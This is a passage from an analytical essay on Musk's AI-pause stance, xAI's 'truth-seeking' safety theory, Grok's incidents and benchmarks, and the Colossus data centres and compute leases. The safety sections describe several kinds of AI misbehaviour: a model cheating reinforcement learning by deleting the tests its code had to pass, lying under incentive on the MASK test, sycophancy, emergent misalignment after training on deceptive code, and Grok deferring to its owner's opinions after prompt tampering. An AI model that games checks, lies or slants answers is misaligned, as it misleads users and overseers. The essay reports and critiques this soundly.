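This is below 15 only if *x* is less than about 0.56. So if one more well-funded competitor raises the danger from the others by just 0.6 percentage points, Musk would do better to stay out. He could justify a larger increase if xAI had a higher chance of success or a much safer design. But he testified that xAI probably won't get there first, which lowers the increase he could justify.

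### A game with two laboratories

Even if the argument fails, or Musk never thought it through, recommending a pause while preparing to race could still have been consistent, as a simple game can show.

Two laboratories, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to A, and the second is its value to B:

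| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both laboratories like a joint pause best. Being the only one to pause is the worst result, because the other races ahead and the danger remains. If A thinks that B will pause with probability *p*, its expected values are:

pausing: 4*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p*

racing: 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

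Pausing is better only when *p* is more than one half. If A puts *p* at 0.1, its expected payoff is 0.4 from pausing and 1.2 from racing, so A should prepare to race. It should also recommend a joint pause, which would raise its payoff from 1 to 4. By his own account, Musk put *p* close to zero when he signed. On these payoffs, he could have sincerely supported the letter while ordering chips to build his own AI.

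Now suppose that A cares less about the danger and more about winning, so that racing alone is worth 5 to it instead of 3. Racing is then A's better choice whatever B does. But A would still sign the letter, because it now gains even more if B pauses. As long as B keeps racing, an outsider sees both the worried laboratory and the ambitious one call for a pause, prepare and race. Their conduct differs only if B stops or credibly offers to stop.

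Tegmark's "race to the bottom" defence of technology executives describes the bottom right cell of the table. It is a fair defence of a company already in the race. It applies less well to Musk, who was not yet in that cell in March 2023 and could have stayed out, an option the game does not include.

It also leaves out how A's preparations affect B, which will be less willing to pause if it sees A getting ready to race. So although Musk could recommend a pause and prepare to race without contradicting himself, his preparations made the pause a little less likely. He could have limited this damage by announcing the company with a promise about when it would stop.

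### How little the signature reveals

Critics suspected that Musk was a latecomer who signed to delay his rivals. His defenders think he signed because he was afraid of AI. Either motive would probably have led him to sign, so the signature is weak evidence of which one he had.

Some made-up numbers help here. Suppose that a sincere signer in Musk's position would have signed with a probability of 90 per cent, and a scheming latecomer with a probability of 80 per cent, since a few schemers would have feared the charge of hypocrisy. An observer who began with even odds should then put the chance that Musk was sincere at:

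0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53 per cent

The signature moves the observer by three points. Other conduct would have moved him much further, because a schemer would have had more reason to avoid it. Each row below starts again from even odds:

| What the signer does | Probability if sincere | Probability if scheming | Chance that he is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs the letter | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Discloses his new AI company when he signs | 60% | 20% | 75% |
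| Lets outside auditors test his models before release | 50% | 10% | 83% |
| Binds his company to stop training if its rivals stop | 40% | 5% | 89% |

Musk did the first of these in March 2023. He did not do the second, and that counts against him by an amount that depends on how common such silence is among sincere people. On the numbers in the table, 40 per cent of sincere signers and 80 per cent of schemers would have said nothing. Signing and staying silent together would then lower the chance of sincerity to about 36 per cent:

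(0.9 × 0.4) ÷ (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36 ÷ 1.00

But start-ups often keep quiet while they recruit. If 70 per cent of sincere founders would also have said nothing, the observer's estimate returns to almost exactly its starting value of 50 per cent.

The two types are also simpler than real people. Musk could have both feared AI and been glad to see OpenAI delayed, and nothing in his explanations rules that out. His warnings from 2014 and 2017 make it hard to believe that he invented the fear, so the schemer who felt no fear at all is the less likely of the two. The warnings are much weaker evidence of what he would give up because of that fear. He could hardly have taken the most revealing test in the table, stopping when rivals stop, in March 2023, because xAI had no model to hold back.

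## The claim that a "maximally truth-seeking" AI is a safe one

Musk's case for building his own AI depends on it being safer than a rival's. He has argued since April 2023, with little variation, that an AI that seeks truth above all would find people interesting and therefore keep them alive.

### From TruthGPT to truth, curiosity and beauty

Musk set out the idea in an interview with Tucker Carlson that Fox News aired on 17 April 2023. He wanted to build "TruthGPT", an AI that tries to understand the universe. Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson* quoted him as saying that such an AI "is unlikely to annihilate humans because we are an interesting part of the universe". He also accused OpenAI of "training the AI to lie", TechCentral reported, and Fortune noted his worry that ChatGPT was learning to be politically correct. Musk has continued to link his theory of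 safety to his complaint about biased chatbots.

He gave a fuller version on 14 July, in the audio talk that launched xAI, where he also called the company "definitely in competition" with OpenAI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). According to a machine transcript published by Readwise, Musk said an AI might never fully reach the truth but should always aspire to it and try to reduce the error in its beliefs. He thought a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would find humanity much more interesting than its absence, and said that even Mars, which he loves, is less interesting than an Earth with people on it.

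Musk also objected to programming a fixed morality into an AI, because someone could flip it into its opposite. He called this the Waluigi problem, after Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's games. CMSWire's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries* quotes him as saying that if you make Luigi, "you risk creating Waluigi at the same time". He argued that nobody could invert an AI that sticks to reality, because physics has no such opposite.

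Musk used HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as his example of what lying does to a machine. HAL has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and to keep them from knowing about it. On Musk's reading, HAL decides to satisfy both orders by delivering the astronauts dead.

By January 2026, Musk had added beauty to truth and curiosity as values he wanted AI to have. "Truth will prevent AI from going insane," he said on the podcast *Moonshots*, according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2026). He said curiosity would lead an AI to foster every kind of sentience and a sense of beauty would make the future great, but he did not explain how to train a model to have that sense.

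The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Elon Musk*, got the most detailed defence out of him a few weeks later. Musk's argument there and in the earlier versions runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI that aims to understand the universe has to seek the truth and be curious about everything.
2. Humanity is one of the most interesting things in the universe.
3. A curious AI will therefore preserve humanity and want to see how it develops.
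4. An AI trained to say what it believes is false, or to act on contradictory rules, may do terrible things.
5. The safest course is therefore to train an AI for truth and curiosity, and never to make it lie.

He told Patel that these were "only probabilities", and that trying was better than not trying.

"Truth-seeking" can mean having accurate beliefs, making honest statements, or wanting to learn, and an AI could do one without the others. A good spy, for example, has accurate beliefs but lies about them, and a crank can be sincere about beliefs that are wrong. Musk's argument depends on the AI wanting to learn, but most of what he says about rival chatbots concerns honesty, and his examples from engineering concern accuracy.

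### Training a model to deceive

Musk's warning against teaching an AI to deceive is the best-supported part of his argument. Jan Betley and colleagues tested something close to this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. The retrained model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AIs should enslave humans. It did this about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

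In another version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the malicious answers almost disappeared. Since the code was the same, the deception seems to have caused them. This is good evidence that a narrow habit of misleading people can lead to worse behavior, as Musk feared.

It is weaker evidence against ChatGPT, because a developer can train a chatbot to decline a question or answer blandly without training it to say things it takes to be false. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, discuss Musk's plan in "More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book", an online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that companies' efforts to avoid offence make chatbots "mealy-mouthed" and may bias some of their answers, but they don't think this has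 much bearing on what a superintelligence would eventually pursue.

HAL is also a strange example for Musk to choose. HAL's beliefs about the monolith are correct. It kills because its orders conflict and it has no strong enough reason to keep the crew alive. More truth-seeking would not have given it that reason, although briefing the astronauts honestly would have removed the conflict.

There is less evidence for the Waluigi worry, which is that training an AI to hold a value risks producing the opposite value. If so, xAI might end up with an AI that prefers boring moon rocks to people. But Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, pointed out that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard not to praise Hitler, and ChatGPT refused to praise him. Betley and colleagues later showed that training a model on bad behaviour can make it behave badly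 in general, but this doesn't show that teaching good values is risky.

### Knowing the truth and wanting good things

Patel objected that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were rigorous about physics and discovered new science, but nobody would want the regimes they served to gain power as a result. Musk answered that scientists stuck in a system need not believe in it. He cited the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said had nearly been executed for wanting to go to the moon instead of making weapons. Patel replied that von Braun then helped the Nazis anyway.

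Patel's argument is the stronger one here. Von Braun's rockets worked regardless of what he thought of the regime, so his skill at finding the truth was compatible with serving the regime. The forum post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* makes the general point that people mostly value truth because it helps them get something else. That goal can be harmful, as when a poisoner needs accurate beliefs about poison.

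This worry is practical as well as philosophical because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a program or a person scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can sometimes earn a high score by cheating, for example by deleting the test that its code was supposed to pass. Patel asked how xAI would prevent this once people could no longer check the work. Musk replied, "Reality is the best verifier," and gave the example of a badly designed rocket blowing up.

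This is a reasonable answer for rockets, but as Patel said, an AI could be right about the physics and still lie to people about what it had done. Musk first replied that humans fool each other all the time. His second answer was better. He said xAI was working on "debuggers" to trace a mistake or an attempted deception to its origin inside the model, and he praised Anthropic's work on this. Such tools would help with an AI that had any goal, so they are a reason to trust a developer that has them and only indirectly a reason to favour a truth-seeking model.

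### Interest is not care

Even if xAI managed to build an AI whose main goal was to understand the universe, it could still harm people. Alexander replied that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might also learn what it wanted from people and then lose interest in them.

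Musk's best response, which he gave to Patel, is that killing everyone would free enough resources for only a tiny number of extra robots, all much the same, and would destroy whatever the AI could learn from watching humanity develop. This argument counts against extermination, but not against keeping people captive for experiments. As an invented example, suppose a free humanity is worth 100 units of knowledge to the AI, and the resources people use would yield 1 unit if spent on something else. Killing everyone would then leave the AI 99 units worse off. But if keeping a small captive population for experiments would yield 120 units, the AI would choose that over leaving people free.

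If Anyone Builds It makes the same objection in terms of efficiency, arguing that happy, healthy and free people are not a particularly efficient way to turn resources into truths. Musk would need to show that people are most interesting when they are free and doing well. That might be true, since a captive population would not build a civilisation worth watching, but he mostly asserted it without argument.

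Patel also pointed out that humans are trying to understand the universe but have not tried to expand the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that people had at least set up protected areas for them. When Patel asked whether this was the best humans could hope for, Musk said he expected Grok to want human civilisation to expand, and that he would tell it, "that's your daddy". Telling Grok this may be sensible, but it adds a duty to humans that doesn't follow from curiosity. Beauty, in the *Moonshots* interview, looks like another such addition. If xAI has to add some values deliberately, its plan is closer to those of its rivals than Musk suggests.

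### Giving an AI the goal, and changing it later

Alexander thought the more basic problem was that nobody knew how to give an AI an exact goal. A developer can reward an AI for behaving curiously, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. An AI that explores jungles and sends probes to Neptune might want to understand the world, or it might want to be certain about the position of every atom in the solar system, in which case it would prefer an empty solar system. He said this problem was no worse for xAI than for other developers.

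Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, saw a disadvantage particular to Musk's plan. Musk could order an obedient AI to be curious, then order it to stop if it began dissecting people, but he could not reverse the decision if he made curiosity the AI's deepest goal. Alexander otherwise liked the plan, and shared Musk's dislike of permanently fixing one group's morality in place.

Musk told Patel that no one could keep control of machines with a million times more intelligence than all humans, so their values have to be good. If he is right, obedience only delays the loss of control. Alexander wanted that delay, because people with capable and obedient AI systems could think harder about what goal to choose. Whether to choose now or later depends on how soon control will fail, and neither Musk nor Alexander had much evidence about that.

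### Who decides what is true

Training a model for truth requires someone to mark its answers right or wrong. Mathematics and engineering have proofs and tests for this, but for politics and recent history the developer chooses the sources and the graders. At the 2023 launch, Musk suggested that on subjective questions the AI should explain which answer follows from which beliefs. That is a good rule, but someone still has to decide which questions are subjective.

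In June 2025 Grok told a user of X that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Most published counts of deaths supported this answer. Musk called it "objectively false", complained that Grok was parroting the established media, and said he was working on it. A few days later he said xAI would use Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and retrain the model on the result. Musk may have believed that the sources were biased, but he was now correcting his own company's model on a contested political question, which is what he had accused OpenAI of doing.

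### What happened when xAI changed Grok's instructions

A developer can also steer a chatbot through its system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and xAI reversed it.

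On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering posts on X about baseball and other unrelated subjects with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk, who grew up there, had promoted the claim, and a South African court had dismissed it that February as "clearly imagined". xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt early that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies and values. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, review any change before it took effect, and monitor the chatbot around the clock.

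Publishing the prompts was a step towards openness that few other developers took. But the episode showed how easily one person could make Grok push a political conclusion, and nobody outside xAI could check who had done it or why.

In early July xAI added an instruction that Grok should not avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them well. On 8 July the chatbot praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations against people on X. xAI deleted posts and removed the instruction. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated".

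Four days later the company apologised and gave a different technical cause. It said that an update to code outside the language model had restored old instructions for 16 hours, including ones to match the tone of a user's post and not to worry about offending the politically correct, and that this had led Grok to echo extremist posts. *If Anyone Builds It* blames the "politically incorrect" line and treats the episode as proof that nobody can engineer exact desires into an AI. xAI's explanation is at least as plausible, since a chatbot that copies the tone of extremists will sound like one. But it does little to support the truth-seeking thesis, because a few lines about tone were enough to override Grok's supposed attachment to truth.

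xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, without a safety report. Within days, users noticed that the model sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction to do this in the prompt and thought that it was probably unintended.

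xAI agreed. It explained that the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, and had then looked for what xAI or Musk thought so as to align itself with the company. It changed the prompt to have Grok form its own view. Nothing suggests that Musk ordered the searches, so this was no deliberate fraud. All the same, an AI whose purpose is to find the truth had treated its owner's opinion as a good place to look.

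Grok's replies to users that November included the claim that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said people had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts.

### Accuracy, honesty and slant

Embarrassing answers are easy to collect for any chatbot, so systematic tests are a fairer guide to accuracy. Grok's results vary widely with the test and the version. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools 200 extracts from news articles and asked them for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Grok 3 was wrong 94 per cent of the time, the worst result of the eight. ChatGPT's search tool was wrong 67 per cent of the time and Perplexity's 37 per cent. The test covered only finding sources, and many of Grok's failures were invented or broken links.

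Later models did much better on general knowledge. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis put 6,000 difficult questions to a range of models. It also measured how often a model that didn't know the answer gave a wrong one instead of admitting ignorance:

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers when it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 39% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | about 39% | about 80% |
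| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 36% | 48% |

No model in the comparison scored higher than Grok 4 on knowledge, and its bluffing rate was lower than GPT-5's but higher than Claude's. The rate fell to 22 per cent in Grok 4.20, a version from early 2026, which was the lowest Artificial Analysis had recorded by then. This is the best evidence that xAI has made progress on truthfulness.

Lying is different from bluffing and needs its own test. The Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI, and the data company Scale AI published one called MASK in March 2025. The testers ask a model a factual question neutrally to find out what it believes. They then give it a reason to say otherwise, such as a job as a company's press officer, and check whether it contradicts that belief. Grok 2 lied in 63 per cent of cases, the highest rate among 30 models, though no model was honest even half of the time.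 The researchers also found that more capable models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, which is direct evidence against treating accuracy and honesty as the same thing.

xAI's own documents reported a MASK dishonesty rate of 43 per cent for Grok 4 in August 2025 and 49 per cent for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 that November. On a separate test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, the rate rose from 7 to 19 per cent. xAI deserves credit for publishing figures that reflect badly on it. But if truthfulness were the company's main safety measure, a new model that did worse on both tests should have troubled it more than it seems to have done.

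Political slant is harder to measure because testers have to decide what counts as neutral. In May 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall partly avoided this problem by asking about 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Respondents saw most of the models as leaning left. They rated OpenAI's models furthest left, xAI's second furthest and Google's closest to neutral.

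Anthropic, a rival of xAI, took another approach that November. It gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides and used its own model, Claude, to judge whether the two answers were equally helpful. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent for even-handedness, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97 and ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 at 95, GPT-5 at 89 and Meta's Llama 4 at 66. Anthropic had no reason to favour a competitor's model, so this is a strong result for Grok.

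As its July failure would suggest, Grok did badly when tested on antisemitism. In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, scored six chatbots on how well they recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist claims. Claude got 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57 and Grok 21, the lowest score.

The New York Times put 41 political questions to versions of Grok with different system prompts and found that by 11 July 2025 xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. Some of these shifts may have corrected an earlier lean to the left, as Musk intended, but they came from xAI's new instructions rather than from any change in the facts over those weeks.

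## The growth of Grok and the Colossus data centres

Grok-1 used about a seventh of the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. Fifteen months later xAI released Grok 3, which used more than twenty times as much as GPT-4.

### The compute behind each model

xAI does not publish its training compute. The figures below for Grok 2, 3 and 4 are Epoch AI's estimates. The last column divides them by 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, rounded.

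| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | 3 × 10²⁵ | about 1.5 |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | about 23 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 25 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | unknown | unknown |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | unknown | unknown |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | unknown | unknown |
| Grok 5 | still unreleased in late November 2026 | unknown | unknown |

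Grok 2 was probably the first Grok model above the letter's threshold, but its lead over GPT-4 is smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. Grok 3 leaves no such doubt:

(4.6 × 10²⁶) ÷ (2 × 10²⁵) = 23

If GPT-4's compute was at the top of Epoch's confidence interval, Grok 3's multiple of it falls to about 10. Musk said that Grok 3 had ten times the compute of Grok 2, which would also lower the multiple, to about 15.

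The available hardware fits Epoch's estimate. xAI had 100,000 H100 chips when it began, and at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each they would have needed:

(4.6 × 10²⁶) ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.15 × 10⁷ seconds, or 133 days

Musk announced in early January 2025 that the main training run was finished, about four months after the chips came online. xAI had been adding more chips in the meantime.

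The estimate for Grok 4 is less certain. xAI said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of the initial training, so the true total may be well above Grok 3's. For Grok 4.5, the company disclosed only that it used tens of thousands of Nvidia's GB300 chips. As a guess, if each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for 90 days, 30,000 chips would complete about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations, half of Grok 3's total, and 90,000 would complete about 7 × 10²⁶. Newer Grok models therefore did not necessarily take more computation to train.

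Grok 5 is late. Musk first promised it for the end of 2025 and then for early 2026. In the prospectus for its share sale in May 2026, SpaceX described Grok 5 as "currently being trained at COLOSSUS II" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Faster than the industry, from far behind it

Epoch AI has found that the compute used for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. From Grok-1 to Grok 3, xAI's grew about 159-fold in 1.29 years:

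159^(1 ÷ 1.29) ≈ 50

That is fiftyfold a year, roughly ten times the usual growth factor. But xAI started far below the frontier, and a latecomer with money can buy in one order what its rivals accumulated over several years. A fairer comparison starts from GPT-4, which OpenAI released 1.93 years before Grok 3:

23^(1 ÷ 1.93) ≈ 5

Grok 3 was about as large as a frontier model would have been in early 2025 if the industry had kept to its trend. xAI caught up very quickly, but it did not push training compute much beyond that trend. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 used less than 10% more training compute than Grok 3.

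Neither model broke the letter's literal terms, since the minimum six-month pause would have ended in September 2023. xAI complied less well with the letter's purpose, because its models went from below GPT-4's level to far above it while the joint safety rules still did not exist.

### Building Colossus

xAI trained Grok 2 on about 24,000 H100s that it rented from Oracle. In July 2024, Musk explained why the company would build its next system itself. Its competitiveness, he wrote on X, depended on "being faster than any other AI company", and this was the only way to catch up. For once, he gave competitive pressure as the reason in so many words.

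xAI built Colossus in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, so it didn't have to construct a new building. In early September 2024 Musk announced that 100,000 H100 chips were online after 122 days of work. xAI said others had told it to expect 24 months. It then doubled the number of chips to about 200,000 in a further 92 days.

That September, The Information reported that Sam Altman had told Microsoft executives he was worried xAI might soon have more computing power than OpenAI. If the report was right, Musk's building programme was adding to the pressure on the company he had asked to pause, even before xAI produced a competitive model.

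Colossus 1 needed about 150 megawatts at its peak in 2024. By May 2026 it held more than 220,000 chips and offered over 300 megawatts of computing capacity. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, making it the largest operating AI data centre in Epoch AI's ranking. Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)*, a note for investors, reported that SpaceX expected to have about 3 gigawatts (3,000 megawatts) by the end of the year and to add another 10 gigawatts in 2027.

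The last target may be out of reach. At the note's estimate of $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, 10 gigawatts would cost $300 billion to $500 billion. The analysts also called finding the land, power and chips in a year "a massive ask".

### The gas turbines

The local grid could not deliver 150 megawatts as quickly as xAI wanted, so the company brought in gas-turbine generators by truck, starting with 14. In spring 2025, volunteers flew over the site with a heat-sensing camera and found at least 33 generators giving off heat, for which xAI had no air permit.

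xAI and local officials treated the turbines at Colossus as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without a permit. Environmental groups said the law contained no such exemption for a power plant of that size. The county health department granted a permit in July 2025, after the turbines had been running for about a year, and campaigners continued to object to the pollution.

In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and other groups sued xAI, alleging that it was also running turbines at Colossus 2 without the permits required by the federal Clean Air Act. Reuters reported in July that xAI had installed 59 turbines there without federal air permits. Their potential emissions were far above the threshold for requiring a permit. The neighbouring communities were mostly Black and already had high estimated rates of lung disease.

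A company that is careless about air pollution could still be careful about the danger of an AI escaping human control. The turbines are still relevant because they show what xAI did when a safety process would have delayed it by months. Waiting for permits would have set it back against its rivals, and it twice chose to start without them.

### Where the money came from

Musk moved chips between his companies from early on. In December 2023 he had Nvidia send X 12,000 H100s that it had reserved for Tesla, and gave Tesla a later order in return. Colossus also needed money from outside investors, who put $6 billion into xAI in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. The company raised $10 billion in July 2025, half of it as debt, and $20 billion in January 2026. The four rounds totaled roughly $42 billion.

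xAI's income covered little of the cost. The company lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, including revenue from the social network X, according to The Next Web's *Grok’s federal stall is undercutting SpaceX’s IPO growth story*.

xAI's merger with SpaceX in February 2026 let Musk spend much more. It valued xAI at $250 billion and gave it a parent with a profitable satellite internet business, Starlink. In June SpaceX sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. SpaceX's capital spending reached $19.6 billion in the third quarter, most of it on AI, and Hargreaves Lansdown expected $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth. If that forecast was right, SpaceX would spend more in those six months than xAI had raised in total as a private company.

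SpaceX was also borrowing. In October it committed to pay about $40 billion over roughly five years for chips and related equipment owned by an entity that the investment firm Apollo manages, according to secwatch.observer's *SpaceX commits to ~$40B GPU finance lease with Apollo-managed entity* (2026), an automated summary of a regulatory filing. Delivery is due to start in the first half of 2027.

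### Did Grok lead or follow?

Grok 3's training run was the largest publicly known when xAI released the model. It is harder to establish whether Grok 3 was also the most capable model, because xAI consistently claimed better performance at launch than outside tests found.

xAI presented Grok 3 as better than OpenAI's GPT-4o, and its reasoning version as better than OpenAI's o3-mini-high on a mathematics exam. An OpenAI employee pointed out that the chart was lopsided. For Grok, xAI had counted the most common answer from 64 attempts, while it showed o3-mini-high without that help.

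Grok 4 has the best claim to have led the field. Musk called it the smartest AI in the world, and for a few weeks independent benchmarks supported this. Artificial Analysis gave it 73 on its Intelligence Index, which averages several difficult tests, against 70 for OpenAI's o3 and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles designed to resist memorisation, Grok 4 scored about 16 per cent, nearly double the previous best for a commercial model. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later. In November 2025 Grok 4.1 took first place in LMArena, which ranks models by having users choose between two anonymous answers, but lost it to Gemini 3 within about a day.

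Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, however, included no Grok model up to September 2026. Epoch combines the results of many tests into one score, its Capabilities Index, and lists each model that reaches a new high. Its list and the Artificial Analysis result from July 2025 can both be right, because the two organisations use different tests and a three-point lead on one index can be absent on another. Together, they suggest that Grok 4 was briefly level with the best models and that no Grok model has been clearly ahead.

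By 2026 xAI's own claims had become more modest. Musk called Grok 4.5 "Opus-class", meaning comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus models, but faster and cheaper. When Grok 4.6 followed in August, 9to5Mac reported that the company claimed it matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Both are claims to have caught up with somebody else's model. On Artificial Analysis' table of 7 September, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 53 points. By 29 September, eight days after the release of Grok 4.7, two newer Claude models held the first two places with 58 and 56. (The company has revised the index since 2025, so these scores cannot be compared with Grok 4's 73.)

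xAI also learned directly from its rivals. At the OpenAI trial in April 2026, Musk said that it had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which is a cheap way to approach a leader and a poor way to pass one. He said that AI companies generally do this to each other.

Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok because rival tools worked better, and that some people inside xAI were using Claude to write code. By the end of March 2026, all eleven researchers who had founded xAI with Musk had left.

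A follower such as xAI can still intensify the AI race if it is close enough to force the leaders to release sooner or charge less. Altman's reported worry about Colossus suggests that the threat alone had some effect. It is much harder to support the charge that Musk, at least through Grok, pushed AI capabilities further than they would otherwise have gone.

### The leases to Anthropic and Google

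Musk's largest contribution to frontier AI may be the chips he rents out. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported that Anthropic would also get newer chips at Colossus 2, and would use the capacity mainly for inference (running finished models for customers). SpaceX moved its own training to Colossus 2. It told investors that the deal would "monetize unused compute capacity", and later signed up Google too.

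Reports of Anthropic's monthly payment differ, with some giving $1.25 billion and others $3.1 billion. Both figures come from filings with the American securities regulator, and they describe the arrangement at different times:

| | Anthropic, in SpaceX's prospectus (May 2026) | Anthropic, in its own filing (October 2026) | Google, in SpaceX's filing (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion once all the capacity is delivered | $920 million from October 2026 |
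| Runs until | May 2029 | 2029 | June 2029 |
| Greatest total | nearly $45 billion | $120.5 billion | about $30 billion (33 months at the full price) |
| Either side can give 90 days' notice | from about August 2026 | from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other | after 31 December 2026 |

The first price comes from the original contracts, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported it the day SpaceX disclosed it. The companies added agreements and amendments between May and October, so this smaller figure is out of date. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* explained that the $3.1 billion price applies once SpaceX has delivered everything in the enlarged contracts, which Anthropic expected in December 2026.

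Neither is what Anthropic paid over the summer. SpaceX reported that an unnamed "Customer B" provided 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion. Bloomberg's source identified the customer as Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*. If that is right, the average monthly payment was:

0.345 × $14.6 billion ÷ 3 ≈ $1.7 billion

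This falls between the two prices, as it should if SpaceX was still delivering the extra capacity.

The price Google pays is less certain, because The New York Times put it at about $800 million a month and the filing lists $920 million. Google can pay proportionately less if SpaceX delivers less than it promised, which might explain the difference, but nobody has confirmed this.

The $120.5 billion is also a maximum that SpaceX cannot count on receiving. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings, reports that the first contracts would have let either side leave by early November 2026, while the earliest exits under the later ones are in early April and at the end of May 2027. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* treated Anthropic's right to leave as a risk to SpaceX's revenue.

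SpaceX also has the right to leave the deal. Musk wrote on X in June that the short term was "our request, not theirs", because he thought "we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

### How a landlord can speed up the race

Before the merger with SpaceX, xAI had far more hardware than it could use. *"Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them"*, an IBTimes UK article, cites a New York Times report that Colossus ran at less than half of its computing capacity during 2025. By renting the idle chips to Anthropic, SpaceX put them to use at a company whose models were ahead of Grok.

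That Anthropic uses them mainly for inference makes less difference than it may seem. A developer has to divide its chips between serving customers and training new models, so renting more for the first leaves more of its own for the second. Serving more customers also brings in money for the next training run. For a sense of the quantity involved, if all 220,000 chips in Colossus 1 were H100s (some are faster), they could repeat the whole of Grok 3's training in about two months:

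(4.6 × 10²⁶) ÷ (220,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.2 × 10⁶ seconds, or 60 days

The rent also helps to pay for more data centres. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's quarterly AI revenue had nearly tripled to $7.6 billion and passed Starlink's. By the estimate above, Anthropic provided about two thirds of that AI revenue. SpaceX can rent out the new data centres too, and so increase the total supply of computing power to the leading developers regardless of demand for Grok.

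Over several years, Anthropic would probably have found the chips elsewhere. In November it disclosed commitments of about $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and the most it could pay SpaceX is equivalent to about 13 per cent of that. But in 2026 computing power was scarce, rents were rising, and few other suppliers are likely to have had a finished data centre of that size half idle. The leases probably brought some of Anthropic's work forward by months, about the length of the pause Musk had asked for.

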